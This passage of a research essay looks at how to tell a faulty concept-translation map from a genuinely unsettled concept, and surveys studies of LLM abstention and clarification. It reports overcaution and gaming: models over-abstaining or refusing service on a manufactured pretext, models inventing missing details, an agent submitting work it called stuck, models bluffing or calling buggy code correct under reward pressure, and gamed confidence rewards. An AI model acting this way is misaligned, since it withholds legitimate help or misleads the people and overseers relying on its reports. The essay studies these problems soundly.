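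A clarifying question also works differently when the concept is unsettled. If there are two Anas in the building, someone who asks for Ana already has one in mind. Someone who asks whether the copy is Ana may have nothing more precise in mind, so they would have to make a new decision to answer "Do you mean her body or her memories?"

### Mistaking one failure for the other

If engineers call a failed translation "indeterminate", they leave the fault in place. The reporter that can't find the diamond behind the machinery may output "ambiguous", and the engineers may then pass the case to philosophers instead of improving the reporter. Continued disagreement won't prompt the engineers to look again, because people expect philosophers to disagree. An organisation could also mislabel cases deliberately. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows that an institution can lower a model's confidence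 in chosen cases and use the uncertainty as a pretext for refusing service.

The opposite mistake is to call an unsettled concept "broken". The engineers then retrain the map on examples of copied people, which somebody has to label "yes" or "no". If all the labellers follow the body rule, the map learns to answer "no", and a decision about who counts as Ana has been treated as a software fix. If the labellers disagree, the map may learn to answer "yes" with a probability of one half, or to base its answer on an accidental difference between the examples, such as the lighting.

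Forcing labellers to choose one answer also discards the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. Had they been allowed to mark every acceptable answer, as in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they could have marked both "yes" and "no", which would have given the engineers a reason to stop retraining.

Which mistake is worse depends on the setting. In a vault, an overlooked fault could let a thief take the diamond, while an arbitrary ruling about rebuilt diamonds might never matter. For a company that sells travel by scanning and rebuilding its customers, an arbitrary ruling could decide whether thousands of people live or die.

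### When an investigation pays for itself

A calculation with invented numbers shows how likely a fault must be before engineers should look for it. Suppose an investigation means a loss of 1 unit and always finds the fault if there is one, while missing a broken map means a loss of 50. If the probability that the map is broken is p, the average loss from ignoring the warning is 50p. Investigating is better when 50p is greater than 1, that is, when p is above 2%.

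The engineers should investigate when the probability of a fault exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of an investigation and L is the cost of missing a fault. If an investigation costs 1, this threshold is 0.2% when a missed fault costs 500 and 20% when it costs 5.

L includes the harm from the next plan that gets a wrong "yes" because of the same fault, so it isn't necessarily close to zero for owners who reject every doubtful plan. Their refusal prevents only the harm from the plan they rejected. L is small if people will use the map once and throw it away, and large if they use it every day to guard a vault.

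Investigations are also imperfect. If one finds only half of the faults, it saves 25p on average and the threshold rises to 4%. It may also do damage when the map is sound. Suppose that in one such case out of five, the engineers go on to force a label onto an unsettled concept, at a cost of 10. Investigating a sound map then costs an extra 2 on average. With an investigation that finds every fault, the engineers should go ahead when

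50p > 1 + 2(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 5.8%. The threshold has almost tripled, but it's still low. Engineers who are 90% sure that a map is sound should investigate anyway.

### When both failures occur together

The p in this calculation is the probability that the map is broken, whether or not the concept is indeterminate. Both failures can occur together, as they do in the face-shape map's confident "yes" about the copy, where the concept supports no single answer and the map would have returned "yes" for a wax figure too. Engineers who are 99% sure that the concept leaves the copy's case open could easily make the mistake of concluding that the chance of a broken map is at most 1% and doing nothing.

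When the translation may have failed, it makes sense to repair it first. People can't make a sensible decision about the copy if the system's description of her might actually be of a wax figure.

Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, allowed for mixed cases. They asked a language model each question ten times, and when the answers varied widely, a second model read them and attributed the uncertainty to an ambiguous question, a gap in the first model's knowledge, or both. The researchers then clarified the questions and measured how far the uncertainty fell. When Llama 3 answered a set of ambiguous trivia questions, uncertainty fell by 37.1% where the diagnosis was ambiguity, 28.1% where it was both and 24.3% where it was a knowledge gap.

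The order is as expected, but the differences are modest, and clarification helped even where the question was supposedly clear. Nan and colleagues had no correct diagnoses to compare theirs with, but they have stronger evidence that the right remedy matters. When they gave GPT-4o the knowledge it seemed to lack on difficult physics questions, its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 72.2%. Even a good diagnosis doesn't guarantee a large improvement, though, since the same treatment raised Llama 3's accuracy only from 28.3% to 34.8%.

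### One flag, two flags or two probabilities

A detector could report its findings in several ways. The table uses invented probabilities and assumes that a two-flag detector raises each flag when its probability passes 50%.

| Case | One flag | Two flags | Probability that the map is broken | Probability that the concept is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The face-shape map judges the wax figure. | Warning | Broken map | 95% | 1% |
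| A better map judges the copy. | Warning | Unsettled concept | 5% | 90% |
| The face-shape map judges the copy. | Warning | Both | 80% | 90% |

Owners who reject every doubtful plan and never use the translation map again need only one flag. With separate flags for failed translation and an indeterminate concept, people can tell whether to call an engineer or hold a discussion. Both flags can be raised at once, whereas a detector that had to choose a single cause would miss one of the failures when both occur.

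In the middle row, only the "unsettled" flag is raised, so the operators don't investigate the map. They should, because the chance that it is broken is 5%, well above the 2% threshold in the first calculation. The two flags don't show that probability. Reporting probabilities would also let people with different stakes use the same detector, since a vault's operators might investigate at 2% and a museum's at 20%.

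The numbers help only if they are accurate. Engineers can check the probability of a broken map by investigating a sample of the cases given 5% and seeing whether about one in twenty had a fault. They can't check in this way the probability that the concept is unsettled, because no later discovery shows that it was. It may be more honest to have the detector give a probability only for the map, and list the rules that people might be using and the answer each one gives.

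### How current systems handle questions they can't answer

Much of the research on whether AI systems know when not to answer in effect uses one flag for all such cases. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. The questions fall into six groups: the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the model's information is out of date, the answer depends on personal views, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intention is unclear. A question lacks a needed detail if, for example, it asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight.

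Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step cut abstention by 24% on average, and these models often invented the missing detail. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that the way developers reward reasoning affects abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues' main score counts "I don't know", a request for the dog's weight and a remark that experts disagree all as abstaining, so a model can get full credit even if it misidentifies why it can't answer. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) distinguishes between asking for clarification, refusing, deferring and returning nothing.

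Models often detect a problem and answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, the newest of them GPT-4.1. Asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply given the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time rather than asking for clarification. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, found a possible reason. They asked models for things that don't exist, such as the cotangent of −540°. A simple pattern in the models' internal activity distinguished these requests from answerable ones, but it was almost unrelated to the pattern behind refusals of harmful requests. Strengthening or weakening the first pattern changed how often the models pointed out the problem. An undefined cotangent is more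 like an empty concept than like Ana's copy, and nobody has shown that models have a similar signal for competing extensions.

The same tendency affects agents that carry out long tasks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed several necessary details from each or made them unclear. The agents could ask a simulated colleague for the details. Four leading models of the time solved 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information at the start, but only 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask. In the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex found 14% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6 found 61%. But in 45% of one class of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

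Agents are especially unlikely to ask when the gap doesn't stop them working. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6, on 20,160 task attempts. In six out of seven attempts, the goal, the context or a rule was unclear or missing, and in the rest the instructions were complete. Agents completed 13.8% of the tasks when the goal was missing and 77.5% when a rule was missing, but only 4.7% of the runs with a missing rule complied with it. The agents could hardly have obeyed a rule they had never seen, but they could have asked what was allowed. The researchers estimate that answering the questions the agents did ask would have raised success by 24.1 percentage points for missing goals and by 3.2 points for missing rules. A confident "yes" about Ana's copy is more like a missing rule than a missing goal, because the work carries on and nobody has a reason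 to ask.

The rate of clarification requests from a model also depends on the software around it. When information was unclear or missing, the rate was 8.5–10.7% of attempts in three of the four systems that Huang and colleagues used to run the models, and 26.6% in the fourth.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search for sources and write reports. When the researchers removed details from a request, the agents usually showed no sign of noticing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Wen and colleagues argue that agents should distinguish what they can find by searching from what only the user can tell them. An unsettled concept would need a third category, because neither searching nor asking the user can provide the answer yet.

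Training can improve these habits. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. It got better at asking and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. But each gap in their tasks had one correct resolution, which the simulated colleague knew, so the results concern missing information rather than concepts nobody has settled.

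*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a rule that matches the response to the cause. In its example, someone asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film, and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 one. A model that has learned neither answer should abstain, a model that has learned only one should give it, and a model that has learned both should ask which film the user means. To find out what a model has learned, the researchers have it list possible answers and write a more specific question for each. They keep an answer only if the model reliably gives it again when asked the specific question. This method recovered the model's answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset.

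The rule is sensible for films but would be risky for Ana. A model that had learned only the body rule would give one answer about the copy without any warning, which is the ambiguity collapse that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe. If the model had learned both rules, it would reply with a question about which one the user meant, as if the user must already have chosen.

### Paying for the verdict "no fact of the matter"

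Developers who want more abstention can reward it, but then a system may abstain too much. *TIAR* (2026) analyzes a common scheme that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, so a model should abstain whenever p is below 50%. This threshold depends on the payoffs, and would rise to 90% if a wrong answer scored −9.

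Training may not find the best policy even when the payoffs are reasonable. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) put an agent in a maze where it could try to reach a goal for 1 point or walk to a nearby safe square for a smaller reward. Hitting a wall or running out of time earned nothing. With a reward of 0.1 for the safe square, the agent almost stopped going there. At every reward they tried of 0.3 or more, it soon went there every time instead of trying to reach the goal. Once an agent nearly always does the same thing, it rarely experiences the alternatives, so training gets little information about them.

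Their solution changes what training maximises. If p_S is the probability of success, p_E the probability of an error and c a number between 0 and 1 that sets how cautious the system should be, the new objective is

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E)

The first term falls without limit as success becomes very unlikely, so training keeps pushing the agent to attempt the task. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% while lowering the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

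In mathematics and mazes, though, a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. "No fact of the matter" is harder to reward because no test can confirm it. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies verdicts of this kind. In one experiment, a model judges whether a program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. It can also answer "correct", which tests can never fully confirm, so it receives a reward for that answer without a check. Let b be the reward for the unchecked answer, r the reward for a confirmed bug, and p the probability that the model's attempt to show a bug succeeds. Unless pr/b is greater than 1, training tends to teach the model to call buggy programs correct.

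A detector for broken maps would face the same choice. It could prove a fault by producing a clear case that the map gets wrong, or it could report that the concept is unsettled. Suppose a confirmed fault scores 1 point, a failed attempt scores 0 and "unsettled" always scores 0.5. If 40% of the detector's attempts succeed, looking for faults scores 0.4 on average, so training favours "unsettled" even when the map is broken. A reward of 1.5 for a confirmed fault would raise the average to 0.6 and reverse the incentive.

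Too large a reward for finding faults causes the opposite problem. When Bottman and Oblomkov set pr/b to 3, their two code models accepted only 45% and 52% of correct programs. A detector trained this way might send engineers to repair maps that have no faults. They also found that a model may still represent the truth after it stops reporting it. After training had taught a model to bluff in a logic task, a simple classifier fitted to its internal activity before that training could still recover the right answer.

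Rewards for stating accurate confidence can go wrong too, since under some schemes a model gets more reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting very low confidence in it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that small Qwen and Gemma models did this mostly by abstaining, which counted as a wrong answer in the experiment.

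Developers have several partial remedies. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) lowers the reward for refusing during training when a model refuses too often and raises it when the model refuses too rarely. That requires knowing roughly how often refusal is right, which nobody knows for unsettled concepts. Developers could also reward the answer "unsettled" only if the detector also gives two rules that agree on every familiar case and disagree on this one. But one of those rules could be silly, such as "Ana is whoever has Ana's face", so people would still have to judge whether both rules were serious.

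Pairing the test cases makes overuse easier to catch. *AgentAbstain* (2026) contains 263 pairs of similar tasks, and in each pair the agent should carry out one task and abstain from the other. An agent that always abstained would get half of the tasks right but would never get a whole pair right. Engineers could likewise pair the wax figure with the copy, so that a detector that called everything unsettled would get the wax figure wrong.
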